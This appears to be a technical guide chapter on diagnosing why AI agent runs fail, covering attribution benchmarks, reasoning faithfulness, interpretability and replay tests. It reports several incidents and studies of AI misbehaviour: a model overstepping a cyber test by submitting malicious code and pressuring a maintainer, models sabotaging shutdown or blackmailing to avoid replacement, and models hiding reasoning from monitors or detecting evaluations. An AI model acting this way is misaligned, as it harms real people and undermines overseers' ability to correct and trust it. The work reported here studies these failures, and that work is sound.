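LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs of coding, command-line, travel-planning, consumer-service and website tasks, averaging 156 steps each. In half of the runs, the agents continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive step. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The methods' step accuracy was 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When but only 2.8% to 13.2% on LongRCA Bench, where FALAT scored lowest. A random guess among 156 steps would be right less than 1% of the time, so 13.2% is well above chance, but it is too low for an engineer to rely on.

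The drop could be due to run length, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks and teams. Within LongRCA Bench, every method did best on roughly the shortest fifth of runs, but accuracy did not fall steadily after that.

The researchers' own method, RCTA, reached 24.1%. It uses summaries to find suspicious steps, retrieves their original text, and then looks up the earlier instruction that the agent was following. If the agent only carried out an error already in the instruction, RCTA attributes the failure to the instruction. It named the right agent in 51.1% of runs, a modest gain over the 40.3% that would come from always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task.

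Travel planning accounts for 685 of the 1,140 runs and lowers the overall score. RCTA found the right step in 18.8% of the travel-planning runs, compared with 38.3% of the 128 runs from a coding benchmark. On a sample of 200 runs with equal numbers from each source, FALAT scored 2.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge model and 18.0% with the stronger Kimi K3. RCTA with Kimi K3 had the highest score of any combination, at 31.5%.

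## Why did the model choose the failing action?

In the film-ranking run, DeFA traced the wrong count back to step 16, where an assistant agent left *Demon Slayer* out of a top-ten list. DeFA did not explain the omission. The model may have skipped a row in a long table, misunderstood which films the question was about, or written the list from memory without using the table. A shorter table would help if the model skipped a row, and a clearer question would help if it misunderstood, but neither would help if it wrote the list from memory.

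An engineer can look for the reason in the text the model wrote before acting. She can also change that text, or the prompt, and see whether the model acts differently. If she has access to the network itself, she can examine its internal activity.

### What the model wrote before acting

Most recent models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. This text is the easiest evidence to get because it is usually already in the recording. But it may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not describe what actually produced the behaviour. To test this, researchers can add something to the prompt that changes the answer, such as a hint, and check whether it appears in the reasoning. If it doesn't, the reasoning has left out a cause.

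A model can reach the right answer without writing out much of its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave models maths problems to solve without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. A short chain of thought therefore doesn't prove that the computation was short, though these results don't measure how often written reasoning omits a cause in normal use.

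Written reasoning can also give a reason that doesn't hold up. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing whether models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though the attempt caused no real-world harm.

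The model had written that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If this was an honest mistake, the obvious fix would be to make clear which people are real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by rebuilding the evaluation as a simulation, running the model in it again and reading its reasoning. Mythos 5 again frequently concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. Because the targets in the rebuilt version really were simulated, the investigators had to judge the model's reasons rather than whether its conclusion was true.

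The investigators also asked the model directly about the scope of the task. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked, it said an attack would harm real people. So the model could often work out the right answer, which makes an honest mistake much less likely. A mistake is still possible, because a direct question raises an issue that the model might never consider during a long task. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies.

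Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three others partly to weak operational security. It also identifies two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning explains the incident in AISI's test more convincingly than it explains the other three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the evaluators in those three had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that wrote "this is a simulation" in those tests was at least repeating what it had been told.

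### Replacing one sentence of the reasoning

Suppose the agent in the film run had written "I already know this ranking" before it made the list. To find out whether that sentence mattered, an engineer can keep everything before it, have the agent write a different sentence in its place, and let it continue to an answer. This is called *resampling*, and she has to repeat it many times to separate the sentence's effect from chance. If the agent counts six films, the correct number, in 80 of 100 runs without the sentence but in 30 of 100 with it, the sentence made the wrong answer more likely.

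*Thought Anchors* (2025) applies this test to the sentences in a model's reasoning. It scores each sentence by the KL divergence between the two sets of final answers, which is zero when their distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. In two small open models, sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty had more influence on average than sentences that carried out a calculation or recalled a fact. An engineer reading a long chain of thought should therefore look first at the places where the model chose an approach or expressed uncertainty about one, even if the visible error is in the arithmetic.

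If the model writes a deleted idea again two sentences later, a single replacement will make an important sentence look irrelevant. *Thought Branches* (2025) uses repeated resampling to measure this tendency to reappear, or *resilience*. Resampling also can't reveal a cause that the model never wrote down. If the network had already selected the wrong list before writing about it, every version of the sentence would lead to the same mistake.

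### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Changing the prompt can test a suspected motive. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, by the nonprofit Palisade Research, describes an experiment in which models solved a series of maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Some models still sabotaged it when the prompt included the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down".

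One explanation is that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Another is that they had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and did not know which came first. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), set out to separate the two. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

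| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Warning of shutdown partway through the task | 7% |
| Same, but the prompt mentions a possible shutdown and asks the model to comply | 84% |
| Same, but the prompt gives the shutdown priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same, and the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| First prompt again, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

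The 7% figure overstates the model's resistance because the team counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as a failure to comply, including harmless ones such as submitting the answers early. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage.

The third condition was based on the model's reasoning. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance request, it wrote that it had to finish its task or at least avoid losing its progress. The team tested this explanation by changing the order of priority in the prompt. However, the new prompt also told the model to keep requesting problems. Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently because it treated stopping as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearer instructions rather than the new order of priority.

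The clarified prompts also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempts to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs, so its true failure rate in this setting is very probably below 0.3%. The model showed no sign of a strong survival drive even when it faced replacement, a situation that should have revealed one.

Palisade, by contrast, reported in a September 2025 paper (quoted in CleanTechnica's *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior*, 2025) that several models sometimes sabotaged shutdown even when the instructions explicitly told them not to interfere. The rate reached 97% in some cases. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than the team's own prompts. The team took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording. That is reasonable, but "unclear instructions" explains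 little if every prompt that fails counts as unclear.

The last row of the table avoids this problem by keeping the original prompt and removing the conflict. A survival drive would give a model as much reason to resist after the task as during it, but Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time once the task was finished. This is the best evidence in the inquiry that the unfinished task caused the resistance.

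The team does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. It also found that the models may not have taken the threat seriously. Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of its non-compliant runs under the first condition and 89% under the second. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player might assume that a warning about ending the game is another puzzle.

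Some readers thought the inquiry confirmed the worry. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off, so a model that resists shutdown to finish some maths problems is following the logic they fear. A researcher replied that a goal that comes from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries from task to task, because a developer can write a prompt that puts shutdown first. The disagreement is mostly about whether such prompts would keep working. The critics expect that developers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance, and the team itself describes clearer instructions as a sticking plaster.

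The answer may also differ in other settings. One reader pointed to an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement, even though they had no explicit goal. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports mixed evidence. Google DeepMind found that sabotage for self-preservation fell to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz found that models acted to stop the shutdown of other models even without such language.

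### Finding the feature behind the behaviour

Prompt experiments show which words change a model's behaviour but not what happens inside the network. The network's hidden states are hard to read directly because each number in them usually contributes to many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks these states down into *features*, each of which corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. OpenAI explains that people can often interpret these features, for example as a subject or a tone of voice.

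A sparse autoencoder may have two million features, and most of them have nothing to do with any given failure. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe how OpenAI narrows them down. Their first case was a model that developers had trained to give inaccurate health information. It had also begun to misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. They proceeded as follows:

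1. Find prompts to which the model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and collect 35 pairs of one good and one bad response to the same prompt.
2. Estimate how much each feature contributed to the bad response and how much to the good one, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences over all the pairs and keep the 100 features with the largest.
4. Strengthen or suppress each of these features while the model writes new responses, and have GPT-5 grade them. Changing a feature in this way is called *steering*.

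The exact way to do the second step would be to reset one feature to its average level, run the model, and see how much less likely the response becomes. With two million features that would take two million runs. *Attribution* estimates all of the effects from the slope at the current level:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the hidden state, and ā is the average hidden state over many prompts. L is the negative logarithm of the response's probability, and g is its gradient, which gives the change in L for a small change in each number of the hidden state. Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average and each extra unit lowers L by 0.2. Then δ = 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so resetting the feature to its average would raise L by about 0.6 and cut the response's probability to about 55% of its former value. If δ for the same feature is 0.5 on the good response, the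 two values differ by only 0.1, and the feature probably has little to do with the misbehaviour.

The estimate is poor where the slope changes a lot between the current level and the average, which is one reason for the steering test. Steering also helps show whether a feature causes bad responses or merely accompanies them. Suppressing many of the 100 features made the misaligned model behave better, and strengthening many of them made a separate, well-behaved model behave worse. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared these effects with those of random features, since pushing a network in any direction may change what it writes.

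An earlier OpenAI method picked the features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a normal one. Fewer of those features changed the model's behaviour when steered, compared with the features attribution picked. That method also needs a normal model for comparison, while attribution can work with the misaligned model alone.

The second case was a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. With 148 pairs of responses, the top feature was the same as in the first case. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than strengthening any other feature in the comparison did. Heated political arguments activated it most, and a model steered with it wrote aggressive and often violent rhetoric, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature.

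This feature may not be the root cause of both faults. Amplifying a feature that makes a model write inflammatory text would probably raise its misalignment score whatever had caused the original misbehaviour. Like the braking threshold in the roundabout, the feature may be a way to change the behaviour rather than the cause of the fault. Suppressing the feature gives better evidence of a cause, because it shows whether the faulty model still misbehaves without it. Even then, the feature explains only how the model produces the bad responses, which it came to do because of the inaccurate health data.

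### Did the model know the right answer?

Internal evidence can also distinguish between two explanations when the model's behavior alone cannot. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a set of 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, it answered 62 (48.1%) correctly. The model might have lost track of the facts in the new context, or it might still have had the right answer but failed to give it.

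A model that guessed at random and one that deliberately answered half the questions wrong would both get about half right, so we can't tell from the score alone why a model failed. Goel and colleagues traced the fault to *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws information from earlier parts of the text. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature linked to refusal, and together they reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back up to 93%.

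The harmful sentence was still in the prompt, so the facts can't have been missing for most of the questions. The mechanism is also much simpler than a plan to mislead the user. Goel and colleagues describe their work as preliminary, and a choice between two options is far easier to analyse than a long agent run in which thousands of words could have affected the decision.

### Translating activity into text

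Sparse autoencoders leave an engineer with a list of features to interpret. Newer tools are meant to produce something closer to a readable explanation. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into ordinary text, using *natural language autoencoders*. The *Jacobian lens* is simpler and shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It estimates how small changes in a layer affect the output, averages these effects over many positions in many texts, and uses the average to convert the layer's activity into words.

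Some positions give very noisy estimates that distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activity, makes a separate estimate for each group and mostly discards the groups that produce poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate ideas a model used in its reasoning.

In the film run, such a tool might show whether *Demon Slayer* was active in the network when the agent wrote its list. If it was, the agent probably read the row and then dropped it. But the tool's translation is the output of a trained network and can also be unfaithful, even when it is fluent, so an investigator would need to check it by steering the model or changing the prompt.

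These tools are becoming more important as written reasoning becomes less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Lindsey gives two reasons relevant to explaining failures: recent incidents have created a need for root-cause analysis, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activity into text for monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

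UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from pre-release model tests. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 points out that AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often it happens in normal use. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected, as reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the statement. AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

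The results of re-running a failure are also becoming harder to interpret. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An investigator who rebuilds an incident and sees the model behave well may have learned only how it behaves when it suspects a test. Examining the model's internals could help detect that suspicion, but a company that builds an agent on someone else's proprietary model usually can't do this, because it has only the prompts, the actions and whatever reasoning the provider shows.

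## How can a root-cause explanation be checked?

Engineers who can't look inside a model need another way to check an explanation of what it did. Researchers mostly compare the explanation with what human experts say about the same run, plant a fault and see whether the explanation method finds it, or change the suspected cause and see whether the run succeeds.

### Agreement with human labels

Most scores for failure attribution, including those on Who&When, measure how often a method names the step that human annotators chose. These scores mean little if different annotators would choose different steps. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark, MP-Bench, to measure this agreement. Three hired annotators, each with at least five years' experience in AI, read 289 logs from multi-agent systems. Working alone, each marked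 every step that seemed to help cause the failure and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three annotators marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked the remaining 56.1%.

Some of this disagreement is about how the agents should have done the task. An annotator who expected a web search will mark the step where an agent starts writing code, while one who accepts the code will look for a later mistake, and both choices are reasonable. But the annotators could mark as many steps as they liked, and people who disagree about minor mistakes may still agree about the worst one. The problem is probably smaller than these figures suggest for benchmarks that ask for a single step.

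*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs. Its annotators did have to choose a single step, and they agreed more often. Before any discussion, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is respectable, but it means the annotators disagreed about many runs.

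Which step counts as the root cause also depends on the definition. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 10, and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, lets it through at step 12. Who&When's definition makes step 10 decisive, because correcting it would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would label step 12, because the system could still have recovered until then. A method that follows one definition scores lower when graded by the other, even if its account of the run is completely accurate.

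Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed the labels of 29 Who&When runs and found 14 of them uncertain. They give three reasons, and some runs had more than one:

- In nine runs, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task. In one run, they tried to find a web page by scrolling and later by using a calendar, and made different mistakes each time. No single step explains the whole run.
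- In five runs, the fault lay between two agents. One orchestrator told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven runs, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

GPT-5 named the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones, so some of the judge's apparent weakness is due to doubtful labels. The gap may be exaggerated, because Ma and colleagues noticed the problem while comparing labels with the models' answers, which would draw attention to runs where the two differed. Asking experts to rate whole explanations doesn't remove the difficulty either, since the two Volvo engineers gave different ratings.

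### Guessing the label without reading the run

Labels can also be too easy to guess. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. The agent in these runs serves simulated airline or retail customers by changing records in a database. Most of the failures are omissions, in which the agent gives up while the task is still possible. Since no step in an omission made success impossible, by convention the label marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end.

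They replayed each run to find the decisive step, meaning the first change to the database that made the correct result impossible. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one. The share varies widely with the agent and the task, from none of one model's 30 airline failures to 87.4% of another model's telecom support failures. For failures with a confirmed decisive step, the last-step rule did about as well as chance.

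Naagarajan and Streif recommend subtracting the accuracy of the best rule based only on a step's position from a method's accuracy. Much of the recent progress on Who&When remains after this correction. Always choosing the first step is correct in 15.9% of that benchmark's algorithm-generated runs, while the best published accuracy they cite is 51.6%.

### Finding a planted fault

Planting a fault seems to settle disputes about labels, because the researchers know what they changed. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a careful version with 275 controlled runs of five agent systems. The researchers use ten types of fault, including failed tools and corrupted tool output, and remove the markers they added to the records before diagnosis. They also include runs with no fault, which can show whether a method reports a cause when nothing is wrong.

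Removing the markers may not be enough, since planting an error can leave other traces. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent plays a text game. Each run has 30 steps and one planted error. The benchmark's creators planted the error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run resume. In these runs, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning. A rule that picks the last step with any reasoning therefore finds 99.7% of the errors, whatever the text says, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%.

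A judge that scores well here might be using the same cue. Xu and Gao tested this by writing plausible reasoning into the steps after the error, which moved the cue but not the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost at most nine points, while small models trained on the benchmark's labels lost between 31 and 99. Before the change, these small models had scored almost 100%, 41 points above GPT-4.1, so a leaderboard would have ranked them first even though they were the worst at debugging.

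Natural errors lack the traces that planting leaves, and methods can rank differently on them than on planted errors. AFTraj, another benchmark in the audit, contains both kinds. The table shows how often four methods identified the correct turn.

| Method | Planted errors (108) | Natural errors (55) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier that sees one turn at a time | 66% | 20% | 50% |
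| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| Trained probe of a model's hidden states | 78% | 31% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 55% | 61% |

The word-based classifier ties with GPT-4.1 overall, even though it never compares one turn with another. A developer who chose the probe for its overall score would get a tool much worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on natural errors. The type of task may explain part of the difference, because every coding failure in this test is planted.

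Xu and Gao recommend that benchmark developers check whether a cue predicts the label, whether judges depend on it, how accurate judges are on runs where it misleads, and whether rankings hold under a different mix of failures. These checks matter most for methods trained on planted faults, such as AgenTracer. However, AgenTracer's published scores on Who&When come from natural errors, where traces of planting could not have helped it.

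### Changing the run to test a hypothesis

An engineer who has a hypothesis about a failure can act on it and see what happens. Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer (short for "do-then-verify"), automates this for teams of agents:

1. A language model splits the log into separate attempts, with a new one starting wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model proposes which agent and step went wrong, and why.
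3. It turns this hypothesis into an edit, either to the plan or to an instruction that the orchestrator gave another agent.
4. The system restores the run to that point, makes the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on web tasks from the AssistantBench benchmark. On questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, they succeeded 17.6% of the time in a mixed set and 27.5% in an easier one. Edited runs on maths problems, which used a different agent framework, succeeded 49.0% of the time.

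DoVer counts a hypothesis as supported if at least two of the three runs succeed, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit in at least two runs but got hardly any closer to the answer. In most of the remaining cases the test is inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the edit.

| Tasks | Hypotheses | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
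| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easier | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

DoVer therefore clearly supported or refuted between 29% and 59% of the hypotheses. One refuted hypothesis was that a run failed because a browsing agent didn't find a data file about train passengers. The agent had already opened the file, and when it was instructed to open it, it did so and the run still failed. In an inconclusive case, the edit instructed the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no command for this and scrolled down one page. When Ma and colleagues added the command and improved the agent's handling of PDFs, DoVer could solve this case and two others like it.

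Either verdict can be wrong. A correct hypothesis can look refuted if the agents make a second, unrelated mistake later in the run, and a useless edit can look successful by chance. If the agents would succeed 30% of the time from that point anyway, an edit that changes nothing will still produce at least two successes in three runs with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. DoVer does not control for this. It also took each failure from a single run, so some of the original failures may have been bad luck.

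Luck plays a large part in whether some agent systems succeed. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. It also restarted 536 failed runs from the beginning without guidance, up to three times each, and 6.9% succeeded. The success rate was no better, at 3.7%, when the agents were given a critique of their failed answer.

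One of these successes calls for caution because the benchmark accepted an answer that the agents had no records to support. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the agents never obtained the weather records. On a restart, they answered 30% and admitted that they had relied on general historical patterns.

### Subtracting a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, add the control that DoVer lacks. Their test environment is a simulated back office for an online shop, where an agent issues refunds, sends emails and corrects stock levels. A program checks the shop's final state against the correct one, so no human or language model has to judge the result. They kept 62 stable failures, meaning the agent failed at least two of three attempts at the task and rarely recovered when restarted partway through.

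The model that makes the diagnosis reads the whole run, knows that it failed, and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to its exact state before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times. It then restores the same state and runs five continuations with the agent's original action, which serves as the placebo. The score, called *causal repair*, is the difference between the two success rates:

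causal repair = (successes with the replacement ÷ 5) − (successes with the original action ÷ 5)

In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the check found that its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed several different corrections:

| Correction | With replacement | With original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
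| Look up an order at step 34 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order at step 34 (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change a refund at step 42 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The agent recovered in three of five continuations when left alone at step 42, and in none of the five with the changed refund. A score for a single failure is rough, because even if a replacement made no difference and three of the ten continuations succeeded, all three would be in the same group of five about one time in six.

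Of the 13 models, Grok 4.7 had the highest average score over the 62 failures, at 51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairs of models differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. The Claude models also ran below their maximum reasoning effort, at which Haiku 5.5 scored 47.4.

As a placebo, Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at randomly chosen steps, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A diagnosis that changed nothing would therefore seem to repair more than a quarter of the failures if the placebo rate were not subtracted. After the subtraction, its score was −0.6.

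Naming the last step doesn't work well here either. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 when it could choose any step and 28.1 when it had to choose the last one.

Causal repair and agreement with labels also rank models differently. When Canale and Soulis instead counted the step that most other models chose as correct, GPT-6 Astra moved from eighth to first. This difference may be one reason why the ability to re-run the agents raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3% on TraceElephant, which scores methods against human labels.

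### Diagnosing afterwards and preventing live

Someone who explains a failure afterwards already knows that it happened. Canale and Soulis removed this advantage in a second test. A supervising model monitored each run in progress and could replace one action just before the agent did something irreversible, such as paying a refund. The model was not told whether the run would fail, and 25 of the 87 runs were going to succeed.

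Four models took both the live test and the test given afterwards, on the same 62 failures. GPT-6.1 Sol scored significantly lower live (30.6 points) than afterwards (45.2 points). The other three showed no significant difference, so the gap may be specific to that model.

GPT-6.1 Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, but often early, usually by making the agent read a document or an order, and the agent could still make its mistake afterward. In 40% of the runs where the timing of the intervention and the step named in the model's later diagnosis could be compared, it intervened before that step. A company that wants a model to supervise its agents should therefore test it on live supervision, even if its explanations of past failures are excellent.

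### The repair point may not be the cause

A change that makes a failed run succeed doesn't necessarily correct the original mistake. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund would make the run succeed. Both answers can earn full marks, though only the first addresses the origin of the mistake. Canale and Soulis accept this because an operator mainly needs a correction that works.

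That is a fair standard for rescuing a run, but a designer also needs to prevent the same mistake in later runs. If the refund is corrected at step 40, the agent still hasn't read the policy and will probably make the same mistake with the next customer. The designer can look at what happens after each correction. If the agent reads the policy at step 5 and then pays the right refund without further help, its failure to read the policy explains the wrong refund. If it reads the policy and still pays the wrong amount, something else is wrong, perhaps its arithmetic.

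The same distinction affects the precision figures in *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), which tests a system of the same name on four benchmarks. The system tries three replacements for each step and identifies the step as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. Its precision was 0.72 on school maths, 0.84 on programming, 0.68 on difficult web searches and 0.78 on medical searches. But these figures count a step as correct if some replacement makes the run succeed, which is almost the same test the system used to select the step. The figures therefore measure how reliably the repairs work, and are weak evidence of how often the failure began at the selected step.

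Some of the repairs are doubtful too. The model that wrote the replacements could see the correct answer, though it was told not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues hid the answer, the share of replacements that worked on the difficult web searches fell from 62.6% to 41.4%. A replacement that passes on the answer would make a run succeed at almost any step, so its success doesn't show which step caused the failure. ReplayRCA guards against this by withholding the details of the check and discarding or shortening any free text in the replacement action.

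On the web-search tasks, CausalFlow used a language model to predict the outcome of a repair instead of re-running the agent. Bonagiri and colleagues checked samples of these repairs by hand. After they excluded the unclear ones, 90.9% of the sampled repairs were valid on the difficult searches and 86.2% on the medical ones.

Replay with a placebo can show that a change at a particular point raised this agent's chance of success. It doesn't show that no other change would have worked, or that the same change would help with a different task. When no single change makes a run succeed, as with five of the 62 failures in ReplayRCA, the agent may have made several independent mistakes.

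### When the world cannot be restored

ReplayRCA can restore the shop perfectly because it is a simple program. Before each intervention, ReplayRCA repeats every earlier action and checks that each response matches the original. Few real systems allow this. Who&When's published logs, for instance, contain the agents' messages but not the saved states that DoVer needs, so Ma and colleagues had to run the tasks again and collect new failures. They also had to modify both agent frameworks to save and restore runs, which took considerable work.

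An engineer can partly reproduce a failed run by recording every response from the model and its tools and playing the responses back up to a chosen step. Luan and colleagues reproduced the original failure 80.8% of the time this way, compared with 68.0% when they restarted the whole run. Everything after the chosen step still depends on the outside world. In one case, a Wikipedia request that had worked in the original run returned an error during the replay because the site was limiting requests. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats whether a reconstructed run is good enough to analyse as a separate question, and does not take matching observations as evidence that a repair would work.

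If an agent has paid a real customer or emailed a real person, the engineer can't return the world to its earlier state. She has to build a copy of the environment, as the investigators of the UK AISI incident did, and the agent may behave differently in it. Without a copy, she has only the log and the experts' opinions of it.

Replay also takes a lot of computation. ReplayRCA needs ten continuations for each diagnosis, or 620 for each model it tests. Canale and Soulis used small models as agents partly for this reason and estimate that a leading model would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power per intervention. CausalFlow's repairs cost only about $0.05 to $0.15 each, but its tasks are shorter and it doesn't always re-run the agent.

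Rare failures are the hardest to check in this way. A stronger agent that Canale and Soulis tried produced only three repeated failures in 210 attempts, none stable enough to use. If an agent makes a mistake once in a hundred runs and otherwise succeeds, it will nearly always succeed when rerun from any point before the mistake, so a correction there can gain only about one percentage point over the placebo. The engineer has to test the mistaken step itself, where the placebo repeats the mistake. If the agent mostly fails when it repeats its original action and nearly always succeeds when it chooses again, she has found where the run went wrong, though she doesn't know why the agent made that choice.

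## How does a root-cause finding become a design change?

After finding where a run went wrong, an engineer looks for similar failures, because a repair that closely fits one failure may not prevent the next one. A group of failures that share a description or a cause is called a *failure mode*. She then chooses and makes a change, and tests the new version on cases she did not use for the repair.

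### Why a stress test keeps finding the same crash

Adaptive stress testing can find more failures, but they tend to be near-copies of one another. The search is rewarded for reaching a failure through probable steps. Once it has found one likely crash, a version in which the pedestrian walks slightly differently scores almost as well, while a new kind of crash may take a long search and score lower. The reward also doesn't depend on who is at fault, so a pedestrian walking into a parked car counts as much as a car driving into a pedestrian.

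Corso and colleagues ran into both problems in a simulation of two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. The ordinary search returned 25 failures, none of which the car's designer could use. A pedestrian caused each one by coming too close to a car, typically after the front car had stopped well short of the crossing.

Their remedy is *reward augmentation*, which adds a term to the reward for whatever else the engineer wants from a failure. To reward variety, they cut each path into n segments, take the centre c of each segment, and average the distances between matching centres:

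D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖

A new failure earns more if its paths lie far from those of earlier failures. With the same number of search steps, the results changed as follows:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for variety |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Cars come too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

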